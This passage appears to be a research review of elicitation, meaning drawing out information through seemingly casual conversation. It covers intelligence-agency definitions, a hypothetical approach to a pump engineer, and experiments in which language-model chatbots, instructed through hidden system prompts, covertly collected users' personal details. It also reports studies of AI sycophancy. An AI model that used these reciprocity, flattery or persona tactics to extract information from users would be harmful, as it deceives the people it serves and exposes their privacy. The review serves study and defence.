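# Elicitation by conversational AI: how people are drawn into revealing information, and what automation changes

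## What elicitation is and how an approach is made

Elicitation is the practice of drawing information out of a person through seemingly ordinary conversation, so that the person does not notice what the other party is after. Intelligence services, criminals and commercial competitors all use it. The elicitor steers the conversation, and the target holds the information. Elicitation is a form of social engineering, which means getting people to reveal information or take an action by deceiving or influencing them, rather than by breaking into a system. Until recently, every elicitor was a human who could attend to only a few targets at a time. Language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can now carry on such conversations too.

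American agencies define elicitation differently, which matters for judging evidence. *Elicitation*, a 2021 leaflet from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), describes a structured way of extracting predetermined information from people who do not know they are a collection target. *Human Intelligence Collector Operations* (2006), a Department of the Army field manual for soldiers who gather information from people, uses a looser definition, in which the target need only be unaware of the conversation's specific purpose. Both agencies treat a goal fixed in advance as essential, so happening to learn a secret over dinner does not count as elicitation.

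Descriptions of where elicitation happens have also broadened. In its leaflet *Elicitation* (2012), the US Naval Criminal Investigative Service (NCIS) described elicitation as face-to-face interaction. A year later, NCIS added the telephone, written messages and the Internet.

### Interrogation, phishing and open interviewing

Elicitation is better distinguished from interrogation and debriefing by what the person understands about the conversation than by whether they are in custody. An interrogator questions a detainee who knows that questioning is under way. The Department of the Army uses a separate term, debriefing, for questioning people who cooperate and are usually free to leave, and they also know they are being questioned. But an interrogator can use elicitation too. The Army manual describes taking a detainee out of the interrogation room for coffee and pleasant talk, then steering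 that talk to the topic of interest, so that the detainee may never realise the questioning has continued.

Phishing is the use of a fraudulent message to get a click or a password. NIST's *phishing*, an entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists eight official definitions, most of them built around a fake email, website or business. One is much broader and covers tricking people into disclosing sensitive personal information by any deceptive computer-based means. Under that definition, a chatbot that coaxes out someone's employer and home town would count as phishing. It is more useful to distinguish phishing from elicitation by the victim's mistake. A phishing victim knows they gave up a password but is wrong about who received it, while a target of elicitation may know exactly who they are talking to and not notice that they revealed anything.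 NIST's *social engineering* includes a definition closer to elicitation, since it mentions associating with a person to gain their confidence and trust.

Open interviewing involves no concealment. A detective, for example, tells a witness what the interview is about and then asks questions. Researchers often call this "elicitation" too. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, includes open questions in its alphabetical guide to elicitation, along with the cognitive interview, a method that helps a person remember and report in detail. Findings on these methods concern people who know what the interviewer wants, so they are weak evidence about people who don't.

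### A three-part test of success

Oleszkiewicz, Granhag and Kleinman proposed in 2014 that an elicitor succeeds when they gain new and accurate information, the target does not realize what information they wanted, and the target underestimates how much new information he or she gave. *Eliciting human intelligence*, a University of Gothenburg thesis that brings their articles together, proposes using measures of this kind to compare techniques.

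Researchers can score each part separately. They give the interviewer a file of known facts and count the new ones the target reveals. Afterwards they ask the target what the interviewer seemed to be after and how much of what the target said was new. If a target revealed eight new facts but believes the number was three, the underestimate is five. An interviewer can score well on one measure and badly on another, for instance by asking blunt questions that collect a lot of information but make the aim obvious. The underestimate matters because a target who thinks they revealed little sees nothing to report and no reason to avoid a second meeting.

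This test differs from the agencies' definitions. In the experiments, the target usually knows that an interview is taking place and misses only its aim, whereas DCSA has in mind a target who does not know that anyone is collecting information. Passing the researchers' test therefore shows that a technique can hide what the interviewer wants to learn, but not that it can hide the collection itself.

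### An approach, step by step

Suppose a foreign intelligence service wants to know how far a new naval radar has fallen behind schedule. In Army doctrine, the objective comes first and determines the target, the elicitor and the setting. The radar's chief designer knows the most but has had years of security briefings. The service instead chooses Ines, a hypothetical engineer at the company that makes the radar's cooling pumps, because her delivery dates change when the radar's do.

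The next step is preparation. The Department of the Army tells collectors to review existing files, talk to anyone who has dealt with the target before and, if necessary, observe the target's habits, likes and dislikes. Much of this information about Ines is public. She is giving a talk at a trade conference, and she posts photographs of her sailing boat.

Conferences suit elicitors. Army doctrine favours approaching targets in their natural surroundings, which lowers suspicion, and DCSA warns that elicitors prefer places away from work, where people relax and may be drinking. *Foreign Collection Methods* (2024), a Center for Development of Security Excellence training aid for Pentagon staff and contractors, lists conferences and elicitation among foreign collectors' most common methods.

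The elicitor now needs a persona, an invented character with a name and a history, and a pretext, the false reason for making contact. He poses as Daniel, a consultant writing a market survey of marine cooling equipment. The persona makes him plausible at the conference, and the pretext explains why he wants to talk to a pump engineer in particular. Online, many pretexts are ready-made. DCSA's bulletin *Elicitation* (2025) lists supposed employers on job sites, invitations to collaborate on research, offers of quick money and the private channels of gaming groups.

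Daniel's first conversation with Ines is about boats. According to the Army, rapport is the key to elicitation, usually rests on shared interests, and may take a few minutes or a series of seemingly accidental meetings over months. Rapport here means a sense of ease, liking and mutual attention between two people in conversation. Researchers have not agreed on a more precise definition. In *The Use of the Term Rapport in the Investigative Interviewing Literature*, Neequaye and Mac Giolla (2022) collected 228 publications that discuss rapport in interviews and found that only 32 defined it explicitly, in 22 different ways. Some of these definitions include a successful outcome, so crediting rapport for that outcome is circular. According to Gabbert and colleagues (2020), the most influential model of rapport consists of mutual attentiveness, positivity and coordination.

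Once they are talking easily, Daniel gradually moves the conversation from boats to pumps, and then to the strain of working for large customers. He complains about late projects of his own. Ines, who has had a bad spring, complains in turn that a batch her team finished in March is still in the warehouse. He asks her to clarify something minor or poses a hypothetical case, rather than pressing her about the batch. The Army manual gives these two devices for keeping a topic going. If she becomes guarded, he goes back to sailing and perhaps tries again later. The method includes questions unrelated to the goal because they hide the few that serve it.

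He ends on a harmless subject, a regatta they might both attend. Their discussion of the pumps therefore falls somewhere in the middle of a pleasant hour, and they have a natural reason to meet again. Under Army doctrine, any closing phase should likewise preserve the conditions for collecting more information from the same person later.

The elicitor might be more interested in Ines herself than in the schedule. NCIS says foreign intelligence services typically aim to find and assess people who could become spies, including what they have access to and what might motivate them. On that view, knowing about Ines's bad spring is as useful as knowing about her warehouse.

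### Why harmless fragments matter

Ines has disclosed no secret, and the pumps could be in a warehouse for many reasons. But suppose a shipyard worker has told someone else that the mast section is still empty, and a job advertisement shows that the radar company is hiring software testers for another year. Each fact narrows what the others can mean, and together they suggest that software problems have delayed the radar, probably until the following year.

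Lawyers and intelligence officers call this the mosaic theory. *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (Pozen, 2005) describes it as the idea that items of little or no use alone become significant when combined, because the combination shows how they relate. The paper traces the theory's history in American disclosure law, where it became central to the control of information after the September 2001 attacks. DCSA applies the theory to elicitation, warning that an adversary can gather unclassified pieces over a long period and combine them to learn what it wanted to know about a technology or programme.

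This can be quantified for a method called bracketing, in which the elicitor names a high and a low value instead of asking for the figure. DCSA's example is a range of 10 to 15 kilometres. A target who says only that the truth is towards the high end cuts the uncertainty from 5 kilometres to 2.5 without giving a number. DCSA notes that the elicitor can then adjust the bracket for the next target. If four people each reveal only which half is right, the 5-kilometre range is halved four times, to about 300 metres. Real answers are vaguer and sometimes wrong, so this is a best case for the elicitor, but it shows why a target who judges each remark by itself will misjudge how much it helps the elicitor.

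The mosaic theory explains why small disclosures can do harm. But almost any fact could be part of some mosaic, so the theory gives an employee little help in deciding which disclosures will do harm.

### The methods in the official leaflets

The agencies describe each conversational method mainly so that employees will recognise it. DCSA has the fullest list. NCIS has a shorter one, and an FBI brief for academic and scientific travellers (2011) gives nine examples without explaining them. The table merges methods that the agencies describe under different names. DCSA prints most of the human tendencies in a separate list, so the pairings for mutual interest, bracketing, oblique reference, and surveys and paper reviews are inferences from the descriptions.

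| Method | What the elicitor does | Tendency it relies on | Listed by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flattery | Praises the target's work or asks for an opinion | Wish to feel appreciated | FBI, DCSA, NCIS |
| Quid pro quo | Offers information, true or false | Feeling obliged to return a favour | DCSA, NCIS |
| Deliberate false statement | Makes a claim known to be wrong | Urge to correct others | FBI, DCSA |
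| Criticism or opposition | Disparages the target's project or employer | Urge to defend what one cares about | FBI, DCSA |
| Feigned ignorance | Plays the pupil | Habit of teaching | FBI, DCSA |
| Shared complaint | Grumbles about work | Tendency to complain | DCSA |
| Mutual interest | Claims a common hobby or experience | Wish to be friendly | NCIS |
| Bracketing | Offers a high and a low value | Wish to help; underrating what a rough answer gives away | DCSA |
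| Oblique reference | Discusses a system like the target's own | Wish to seem knowledgeable | DCSA |
| Survey or paper review | Buries the wanted question among others, or asks for expert corrections | Wish to seem helpful and competent | DCSA |

The lists do not fully agree. The FBI includes direct questioning, which is hard to reconcile with any definition that requires concealment. The Army reduces the techniques to mild flattery and provocation, and considers provocation riskier because it can alienate a target if used too early.

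These leaflets are based on practitioners' experience. None reports how much more people reveal when an elicitor uses a method than when nobody does. The one experiment that DCSA cites in its 2025 bulletin concerns whether employees report a suspicious approach, not how well the methods work. The catalogue is good evidence of what trained collectors do and what security officers have learned to look for, but it can't show which methods work best or whether some work at all. Experiments have tested a few of them, though CREST cautions that most research on eliciting information still uses undergraduates as participants.

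### Language models and system prompts

A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that continues whatever text it is given. In a chat service, that text includes the conversation so far, and the continuation is the next reply. The conversation is preceded by the system prompt, a set of standing instructions in ordinary language from the operator, the company or person who runs the service. The operator can use it to set the model's tone, persona and goals. The service sends these instructions to the model at each turn, but the user doesn't normally see them. Someone chatting with a friendly recipe assistant cannot tell from the screen whether its operator has also told it to find out where people work.

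Instructions of this kind can be enough to make a chatbot elicit personal information. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) reports an experiment in which chatbots instructed to collect personal information obtained details such as age, hobbies and job, which participants rarely gave to a harmless chatbot. Some versions asked so openly that participants found the requests too direct or abrupt, so not everything the chatbots gathered counts as elicitation in the strict sense. After the first few turns, one model stopped following the instruction to ask for data.

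An ordinary chatbot responds only when the user writes, so anyone using one for elicitation depends on the target to open the conversation and keep coming back. An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it look things up, send messages, run on a schedule, and store notes that it reads before the next exchange. The difference is partly one of degree, since some consumer chatbots also keep notes about their users. In Ines's case, a chatbot could have handled the small talk and the steering, as long as she came to it. An agent could also have read her posts beforehand, written to her first, and returned a month later with a question about the regatta.

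According to the Department of the Army, elicitors often have to rely on memory because taking notes would reveal what they are doing, and memory alone is generally the least accurate record. A typed conversation removes this old difficulty because it leaves a complete transcript.

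## Quid pro quo

Quid pro quo, offering information to make the target feel obliged to return some, appears in both the DCSA and NCIS leaflets. Researchers have tried versions of it with human interviewers, desktop computers, a robot and language models, but they have seldom tested the form the leaflets describe, in which an elicitor confides something in order to learn one particular thing.

### How one confidence draws another

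Daniel, the false consultant at the trade conference, complains that his projects are late, and Ines, the pump engineer, complains in return. His complaint influences her in several ways at once.

Quid pro quo makes people feel they owe something in return. In the conference talk *Social Engineering by Chocolate*, Melzer (2017) describes responding in kind as a basic norm of human culture, which people enforce with disapproval. Melzer adds that the norm can lead to unequal exchanges, and elicitors depend on that. Daniel, for example, made up his late projects to get Ines to talk about a real batch in her warehouse.

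The remark also suggests trust. Someone who grumbles about clients to a near-stranger takes a small risk, or seems to, and Ines may conclude that he likes her and that she can be equally frank. *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1994 meta-analysis by Collins and Miller, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, for the finding that disclosure and liking reinforce each other. An elicitor can therefore start with a trivial disclosure and let both grow.

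Finally, Daniel's complaint shows Ines how personal the conversation may become. Psychologists call this the depth of a disclosure. People tend to match the depth of what they have just been told, a result that Kwok and colleagues trace to a 1975 study by Rubin. Kwok and colleagues illustrate their own four-level scale with an invented designer, who first mentions sketches for the casing of a new device, then a love of handling prototypes, then doubts about wanting to be creative director, and at the deepest level a fear of being exposed as a fraud.

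This scale does not measure what an elicitor values. A rival manufacturer would want the sketches, which are at the shallowest level, and would have little use for the fear unless it hoped to recruit the designer. Evidence that people match each other's intimacy is therefore only indirect evidence that they will trade technical facts.

Order and turn-taking matter too. In experiments that Aron and others published in 1997, people who answered increasingly personal questions together grew closer. According to Kwok and colleagues, Sprecher later found that small talk did not have the same effect. They also report that in an earlier experiment by Sprecher and others, the outcomes depended on whether partners took turns disclosing. By that reasoning, an elicitor who talks about himself for an hour has not established an exchange of disclosures.

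Sharing a confidence is, at least in theory, better suited to elicitation than giving a gift or doing a favor. If Daniel had bought Ines a drink or repaired her slides, she would owe him something, but she could repay him with thanks or another drink. He would have revealed nothing about himself and given her no indication of how much to reveal in return. He would still have to ask about the pumps, which would expose his interest. A complaint about late projects invites a similar complaint without a question. CREST advises only that volunteering information can encourage disclosure when the interviewer does it carefully.

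### Chocolate for passwords

*Trick with treat* (Happ, Melzer and Steffgen, 2016) tested whether a gift makes people more willing to reveal a password. Seven student interviewers in Luxembourg gave 1,208 people aged 12 to 74 a two-minute questionnaire about passwords. It asked for their current password and later asked whether they had told the truth. Everyone received chocolate in Easter wrapping, and only the timing varied. People who received it at the end were the comparison group, because they had not yet been given anything when they were asked for their password.

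Melzer gives detailed results for the 724 people who said they had answered truthfully. The percentages in the table refer to them.

| When the chocolate came | People interviewed | Said they had told the truth | Gave a password | Gave only a hint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the end | 426 | 255 | 29.8% | 53.3% |
| At the start | 407 | 258 | 39.9% | 47.7% |
| Just before the password question | 373 | 211 | 47.9% | 40.3% |

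In the two early groups combined, receiving chocolate beforehand raised the share of people who gave a password from about 30% to 44%. The share who gave either a password or a hint rose much less, from 83% in the comparison group to 88%, so the gift mostly led people to give a password instead of a hint.

Melzer concludes that a gift works even better immediately before the critical question, but the evidence for this is weaker. The groups given chocolate at the start and just before the question differ by eight percentage points, which chance could plausibly explain in groups of this size. The gap also depends on leaving out everyone who did not vouch for their answers, and the group given chocolate just before the question had more such people. If none of them gave a true password, the share of participants who did becomes 18% with chocolate at the end, 25% at the start and 27% just before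 the question. Giving first would then still help, but the exact timing would hardly matter.

The experiment relied on people's own word that their passwords were real, and they could easily have made one up to be polite to a student who had just given them chocolate. It is still decent evidence that owing a small favor makes people more willing to grant a direct request. Because the interviewers asked for the password openly, it doesn't test whether owing a favor makes people less likely to notice that they are being asked for information.

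### Reciprocity with a computer

People may return a machine's disclosures with their own, even though the machine gains nothing from them. *Intimate Exchanges* (Moon, 2000) reports two experiments on obtaining intimate information from consumers by computer. In one, the computer presented facts about itself before asking participants about themselves, and this reciprocity made them more likely to reveal intimate things. The sequence of the exchange also mattered. The other experiment provided evidence that such exchanges can affect how consumers behave in later interactions. This work predates modern chatbots by two decades, so people seem to need little encouragement from a machine to reciprocate.

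However, very personal disclosures can also put people off. Park, Lee and Yoon, at Yonsei University in South Korea, varied how much a computer agent disclosed about itself and how intimate the disclosures were. Participants matched the agent in both the amount and the intimacy of what they disclosed. But the more intimate the agent's disclosures were, the less participants liked and trusted it. They also expected to grow closer in the long run to an agent that kept to general matters than to one that revealed something extremely personal at a first meeting. An elicitor who needs only one conversation might accept this loss of liking and trust, but one who plans a second probably would not.

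Machines also have no personal life to disclose. In *From Small Talk to Rapport* (2026), a robot designed to disclose a lot talked about its supposed past conversations with other people. Some participants did not seem to regard this as real self-disclosure. One, who wanted the robot to share first, complained that "it's just like trying to trick me into talking". The robot's attempt at reciprocity had drawn attention to its purpose, which elicitors try to avoid.

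A better-chosen disclosure may avoid this. According to the review of earlier chatbot studies in *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026), the benefits of a program's self-disclosure depend on whether it is relevant to the conversation and seems appropriate. Most of those studies used generic disclosures unrelated to the user's concern. A language model can fit its story to what the user has just written.

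### Four kinds of chatbot and 502 people

The most direct test with language models is the experiment in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, by Xiao Zhan of King's College London and three colleagues. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and told them only that the study concerned their experience of talking to a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of twelve chatbots. Participants chatted with it about any topic they liked, then filled in a questionnaire. At the end, the researchers explained the real purpose and let participants withdraw their data. Of the 600 people who finished, the researchers excluded 98 for failing attention checks, hardly using the chatbot or giving uniform answers. That left 502 people, or 40 to 45 for each chatbot.

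The twelve chatbots combined three language models with four sets of instructions:

- The benign chatbot had ordinary instructions and no interest in personal details.
- The direct chatbot asked for personal details openly.
- The benefit-offering chatbot dealt with the user's request and then asked, so it traded a service for information.
- The reciprocal chatbot also helped and asked, but it added sympathy, reassurance and short stories about other people's experiences.

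"Reciprocal" is a loose label here, because the chatbot told stories about other people rather than itself, and expressing sympathy is not disclosure. Participants received all the elements together, so the experiment cannot show which of them worked. Their comments suggest that the stories, the element closest to trading confidences, were the least convincing. A few participants found them "inauthentic" or "unnecessary", whereas several praised the chatbot's empathy and friendly tone, and nobody complained about its supportiveness.

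Zhan and colleagues counted disclosures with NuExtract, a language model built to extract specified kinds of information from text. It searched each conversation for 103 categories, ranging from names to credit card numbers, and the conversation's score was the total number of items found. As a check, one researcher coded 60 conversations by hand. Agreement with the model was high, with a kappa of 0.82 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The score counts every item equally, whether it is a hobby or a health condition, and includes false information such as a made-up name.

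### Which chatbot collected the most

The direct and benefit-offering chatbots collected similar numbers of items, and both collected significantly more than the reciprocal ones. The reciprocal chatbots collected significantly more than the benign ones, whose totals clustered around zero. The paper's abstract can mislead readers about this ranking because it describes the socially based strategies as the most effective.

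Chatbots that offered a benefit did no better at collecting personal data than those that asked outright, although the researchers had predicted they would collect the most. This may be because the two kinds behaved too much alike. Just over half of the direct chatbots dealt with the user's request before asking for personal data, although they weren't instructed to.

The researchers found no significant difference in how often the three kinds of chatbot asked for personal data, so the reciprocal chatbots' smaller total probably does not come from asking less. Their questions stayed closer to what the person was already discussing. An answer about a quarrel at work, for example, can run to a paragraph but contain only one or two items that count toward the total.

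Participants rated the reciprocal chatbots as less of a privacy risk than the direct and benefit-offering ones. They trusted them about as much as the benign chatbots and found their questions about as relevant and justified as the benign chatbots' questions. One person who had talked to a direct chatbot wrote, "I felt like I was being interrogated," but nobody reported discomfort with a reciprocal one.

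The reciprocal chatbots also drew fewer false answers. Zhan and colleagues asked participants whether they had given fake data, and could check some of the replies because Prolific already held basic facts such as age, gender and country of residence. They sampled 70 people who admitted faking and 70 who reported giving real data. Of the 41 admitted fakers whose chats contained something checkable, 40 had given false details. Of the 20 people in the other group whose chats could be checked, 17 had given true details. The table shows which chatbots the 40 confirmed fakers had talked to.

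| Chatbot | Personal items collected | Conversations with signs of discomfort | Confirmed fakers, out of 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | Most (no significant difference from benefit-offering) | 33.6% | 16 |
| Benefit-offering | Most (no significant difference from direct) | 19% | 17 |
| Reciprocal | Fewer | None | 4 |
| Benign | Close to none | Not reported | 3 |

So the longer lists from the direct and benefit-offering chatbots contained more false information. Zhan and colleagues do not report how many true items each strategy collected, so it is unknown whether the reciprocal chatbots collected more of them than the others. In their discussion of limitations, they accurately write that reciprocal chatbots "elicit less but more truthful data".

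Which result is better depends on what the elicitor wants. A criminal who can easily test stolen details might prefer the longer list, errors included, while an intelligence officer who hopes for a second conversation would probably prefer the shorter one. On Oleszkiewicz, Granhag and Kleinman's three-part test, the reciprocal chatbots look better on accuracy and probably on concealment. But the questionnaire did not cover what participants thought the chatbot's purpose was or how much they believed they had revealed, so a low rating for privacy risk is only a rough sign that the aim stayed hidden.

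### Model size and the web form

The largest model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, collected more information than either of the smaller models, Llama 3 with 8 billion and Mistral with 7 billion. Participants were more likely to think it asked for too much, but they rated it no riskier and no less trustworthy.

Some of its advantage may have come from persistence. It tended to ask several personal questions in quick succession, and one participant replied that most people ask one at a time. It also gave better advice and livelier replies. Zhan and colleagues tested only one model of that size, and the only comparison within a model family, between the two Llamas, gave a fairly weak result (p = 0.04). Larger models may well elicit more, but this experiment gives little support for a general rule. All three models are old by the standards of late 2026, and even the largest is modest.

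Zhan and colleagues also compared an ordinary web form with the two chatbots that had drawn the most information, both running on the largest model. For the form, they recruited another 50 people and promised them a more personalised chat in return for optional details such as age, income and religion. Only 12 (24%) entered anything. By contrast, 39 of 40 people disclosed something to the benefit-offering chatbot, and 40 of 43 did to the reciprocal one.

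In conversation, people also revealed things that no form has a question about. One person wanted honeymoon advice and, after a few follow-up questions, explained that they had met their partner at 16 and that their own mother still opposed the marriage. The form's open question got three short answers, including "I like country music".

The comparison favors the chatbots. The researchers chose the two most successful of the 12, and the people who saw the form were recruited separately. The form also had a button for skipping everything at once, while someone talking to a chatbot has to ignore or decline each question. Even so, the gap between 24% and more than 90% is wide enough that conversation probably has a real advantage. The form didn't guarantee honest answers either, since four of the 12 people who used it gave false details, including all three who completed every field.

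Most of what people told the chatbots was not very sensitive. Age, hobbies and country came up most often, followed by gender, nationality and job title. Health and income came up less often. Participants had already given some of these facts to Prolific. They received $4 for a single session of about 20 minutes. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that trust in the researchers may have carried over to the chatbots.

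### Later studies

*Power of Words* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) is the closest follow-up, with a stronger model and more sensitive information. The participants were 84 people in China, mostly from technical fields, with an average age of 24. Each held nine conversations with a chatbot that used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Every version of the chatbot tried to collect personal information without seeming to. One relied on social influence, which includes reciprocity but also appeals to what other people do.

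When the researchers set the chatbot to obtain a particular kind of information, the social-influence version collected the most items of personal information overall, an average of 3.71 per conversation, but only 0.31 of those were of the targeted kind. The version that switched between strategies was the most successful, averaging 1.02 targeted items. This would make sense if reciprocity leads people to disclose more without directing what they disclose, since people who are told something personal choose what to share in return.

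Those numbers may be unreliable. Zhang and colleagues also report that social influence obtained the intended kind of information in 53.5% of conversations, which does not fit an average of 0.31 items unless the two measures cover different things. The study used seven versions of the chatbot and two settings, so an even split would leave about six people in each combination. The researchers did not verify the answers, although participants said afterwards that they had used genuine information. The sample is also narrow, and CREST notes research suggesting that common elicitation techniques work less well with people of different ages and cultures.

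Still, the chatbots in the study obtained more than mild facts. When they sought authenticating details, the kind that help prove someone's identity, they succeeded in 43.7% of conversations. In one case, a person planning for final exams gave a phone number to a chatbot that had offered personalised reminders rather than confiding something about itself. In another, the chatbot tried to get a personal ID number, but the user recognised the risk and took a countermeasure.

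Interviews with chatbot users also suggest that help and attention may matter more than any exchange of secrets. For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 American users who had at some point found a chatbot empathic. Most did not believe that it could care about them or share their feelings, but they reported that its understanding and helpfulness had led them to disclose more sensitive things than they otherwise would have. Because the participants were chosen for having found a chatbot empathic, the study cannot show how common this experience is. But if their accounts are right, a chatbot can lead people to confide in it without seeming like a friend who has secrets to share in return.

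How well language models respond when someone pulls back is less clear. Kwok and colleagues had a language model play users who moved between shallow and deep disclosures, and compared the replies of eight models with those of human supporters. For several behaviours, the models and the humans differed most consistently when the user retreated to shallower talk, the point at which Daniel would return to sailing. The comparison does not show whether a model would handle that moment worse than a person or only differently, and none of the models was trying to collect information.

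None of the chatbot experiments tested whether people reveal an employer's secrets. Zhang and colleagues included conversations about work, but they counted personal details in those as well. Ines might guard a delivery date more closely than her age because her job could depend on it, or less closely because a warehouse delay does not feel private.

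## Flattery, feigned ignorance and the wish to help

Daniel, the false consultant, has to offer something about himself to trade confidences, even if he makes it up. Praise, a beginner's question and a request for advice require less of him, because Ines does most of the talking. Researchers have studied flattery far more than the other two methods, but they have mostly measured how much people like the flatterer, and few have counted what people reveal.

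### How each method gets people talking

Praise can draw out information whether the person accepts it or deflects it. Suppose Daniel says, "Your new pump is the quietest I've come across." Ines might proudly explain how her team managed it. If she is modest, she might answer, "That's really the bearings, and we only changed supplier in January," which deflects the compliment but reveals a recent change to the design. DCSA describes both reactions, saying that some employees brag about their work and others give the credit to someone else.

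A beginner's question puts the target in the role of teacher. Daniel says, "I've never understood why a radar needs its own cooling." Ines replies, "The transmitter runs so hot that our pump has to move twice the usual amount of water." A good explanation needs examples, and the ones she knows best come from her job. DCSA says elicitors in academia often feign ignorance.

Asking for advice implies that the target's judgment is worth having and gives her a chance to be useful. Daniel asks, "What delivery time would you tell a shipyard to plan for?" Ines says, "I used to say twelve weeks, but now I'd say thirty." Her opinion tells him about her company's backlog. A written request to review a research paper works the same way. DCSA notes that employees with security clearances get such requests regularly and that many are harmless, so refusing them all would mean giving up a normal part of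 professional life.

### Flattery between people

Psychologists treat flattery as a kind of ingratiation, meaning tactics people use to make others like them. Gordon (1996), in *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, pooled earlier research and found that ingratiation had a small positive effect on ratings of the ingratiator's performance and a significantly stronger one on liking. Neither outcome shows whether people reveal more information when flattered. The effects varied with the tactic, the setting and how transparent the attempt was.

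According to CREST, flattery can improve liking and cooperation even when the target recognizes it as insincere. Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta tested this in *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010), using a leaflet in which a department store praised readers' fashion sense. According to their university in Hong Kong (HKUST, 2010), people who had only five seconds to answer each question rated the leaflet and the store's sincerity far more favorably than people who could take their time. Chan and Sengupta argue that people who reflect discount the flattery, but their first warm reaction persists alongside that judgment.

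In another experiment, participants chose between a coupon from the flattering store and one from a store that had not flattered them. Of those who chose immediately, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who chose three days later. If conversation works the same way, Daniel's compliments could irritate Ines at the conference and still help him at the regatta. But a leaflet is very different from a conversation, and HKUST notes that one of the studies had only 55 participants, all students. These experiments measured attitudes and a choice in the store's favor, which is at most a mild form of compliance.

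The closest thing to a test of whether flattery gets people to disclose information comes from research on interrogation. The Army's field manual includes an approach called "pride and ego up", in which the interrogator flatters a detainee to get them to talk. Interrogators seem to use it rarely. *A Scientific Perspective on the 2006 U.S. Army Field Manual 2-22.3* (Brandon, Kleinman and Arthur, 2020) cites observations of more than 950 interrogations in Iraq and Afghanistan, fewer than 10% of which included the approach.

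Evans, Houston and colleagues (2014), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Intelligence-gathering Interrogation Techniques*, tested flattery on students questioned about cheating on a test, only some of whom had taken part. The interviewer asked one group only direct questions. With a second group, the interviewer also complimented the students' honesty and played down the seriousness of the offense. With a third, the interviewer used a hostile script, stressing the consequences, attacking the students' self-image and suggesting that it would be easy to find them out.

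Both emotional scripts drew out more information than direct questions did, and by similar amounts. The friendly script left people less anxious. Evans told FIU News (2015) that this may matter when an interrogator has to deal with the same source many times.

This is only weak evidence that flattery works. The students heard praise and reassurance together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. A script with no praise worked about as well. The students also knew they were being interrogated. Dando and Ormerod (2019), in *Noncoercive Human Intelligence Gathering*, point out that 73 of the 196 recruits did not complete the study.

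Later accounts disagree about whether the emotional scripts made guilty students more likely to confess. Dando and Ormerod write that they did, while Brandon and colleagues write that neither script had any effect on admissions. The second account is probably more reliable, since Kleinman, one of its authors, also co-authored the original experiment. If it is right, the friendly script got students to say more about the incident but did not make guilty students more likely to admit their guilt, which they had most reason to hide.

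### Teaching a beginner and helping a stranger

The evidence on feigned ignorance is indirect. People adjust a story to what the listener already knows. *Evidence of Audience Design in Amnesia* reviews experiments in which speakers retelling a video clip used fewer words and gave less information when the listener had also seen it. A listener who pretends not to know should therefore get a longer, more informative account. However, these speakers had nothing to protect, and someone with a secret may find a beginner the easiest person to deflect with a simple answer.

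Education researchers have built software pupils for students to teach. According to *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026), students put in more effort because they feel responsible for helping the pupil improve. But if the pupil is a language model that seems too competent, the paper warns, students may stop explaining and accept its answers. A chatbot that feigns ignorance of cooling pumps would have the same problem, because most users assume it has read about them. Its ignorance is believable mainly on matters it could not have read about, such as what is happening at the user's workplace, and employers often want to keep those matters private.

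Experiments on the wish to help have mostly measured compliance. *New study shows surprising risk created by access to personal information online* (Gambini, 2015) describes an experiment in which people chatted online with a stranger for 10 minutes and asked for a favor that broke the experiment's rules. Of those who knew nothing about the stranger, 9% succeeded, compared with 42% of those who had seen the stranger's profile beforehand, even though they never mentioned what they had read. The successful group said "we" more and "I" or "you" less, so a target who reread the conversation would have found little to object to.

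People also help machines. *How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) found that users gave more help to a computer that had helped them earlier than to a different computer, and that they worked longer and did better work. The study measured effort on a task, and it is unclear how far the finding carries over to answering questions about one's employer.

### Computers and chatbots that flatter

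Fogg and Nass also ran the classic experiment on flattery by machines. For *Silicon sycophants* (1997), 41 people worked on a task with a computer that gave them sincere praise, flattery or generic feedback. The flattery group knew that the compliments had nothing to do with their performance, but they still felt better, thought they had done better and regarded the computer more warmly than people who got generic feedback. They responded similarly to people who got sincere praise. The experiment measured mood and liking but did not test whether the flattered users would tell the computer anything.

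In a later study, flattery improved people's impressions of the computer only among women and only when a cartoon character accompanied the text, according to the abstract reproduced by the blogger Hazel (2008). It also made participants more suspicious of the computer's feedback and less willing to follow its suggestions. These results are less convenient for elicitors, since flattery can evidently increase liking while reducing compliance.

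Language models often agree with users and praise them without being told to, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In one of their experiments, 800 people described a real conflict of their own to a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved. In others, people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict and read a single reply.

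Participants trusted the supportive model about 6 to 9% more than a model that told them they were wrong, and their stated likelihood of returning to it was 13% higher. Nobody tracked whether they came back. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version for comparison, because participants often read "neutral" replies as approval. Some of the difference may reflect a dislike of criticism rather than a liking for praise.

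A side result suggests that affirmation may not make people more open. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those the model had disapproved of apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those it had supported. Admitting fault to a friend is different from confiding in a chatbot, but assuring people that they did nothing wrong may also make them less likely to tell an elicitor about a mistake.

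Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, tested praise and agreement separately. They had 224 Americans discuss driverless cars for about six minutes with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The chatbot was either complimentary or neutral, and it either shifted to agree with the user or kept presenting both sides. The table gives average ratings, on a seven-point scale, of how authentic each version seemed.

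| Tone | Adopted the user's opinion | Kept presenting both sides |
| --- | --- | --- |
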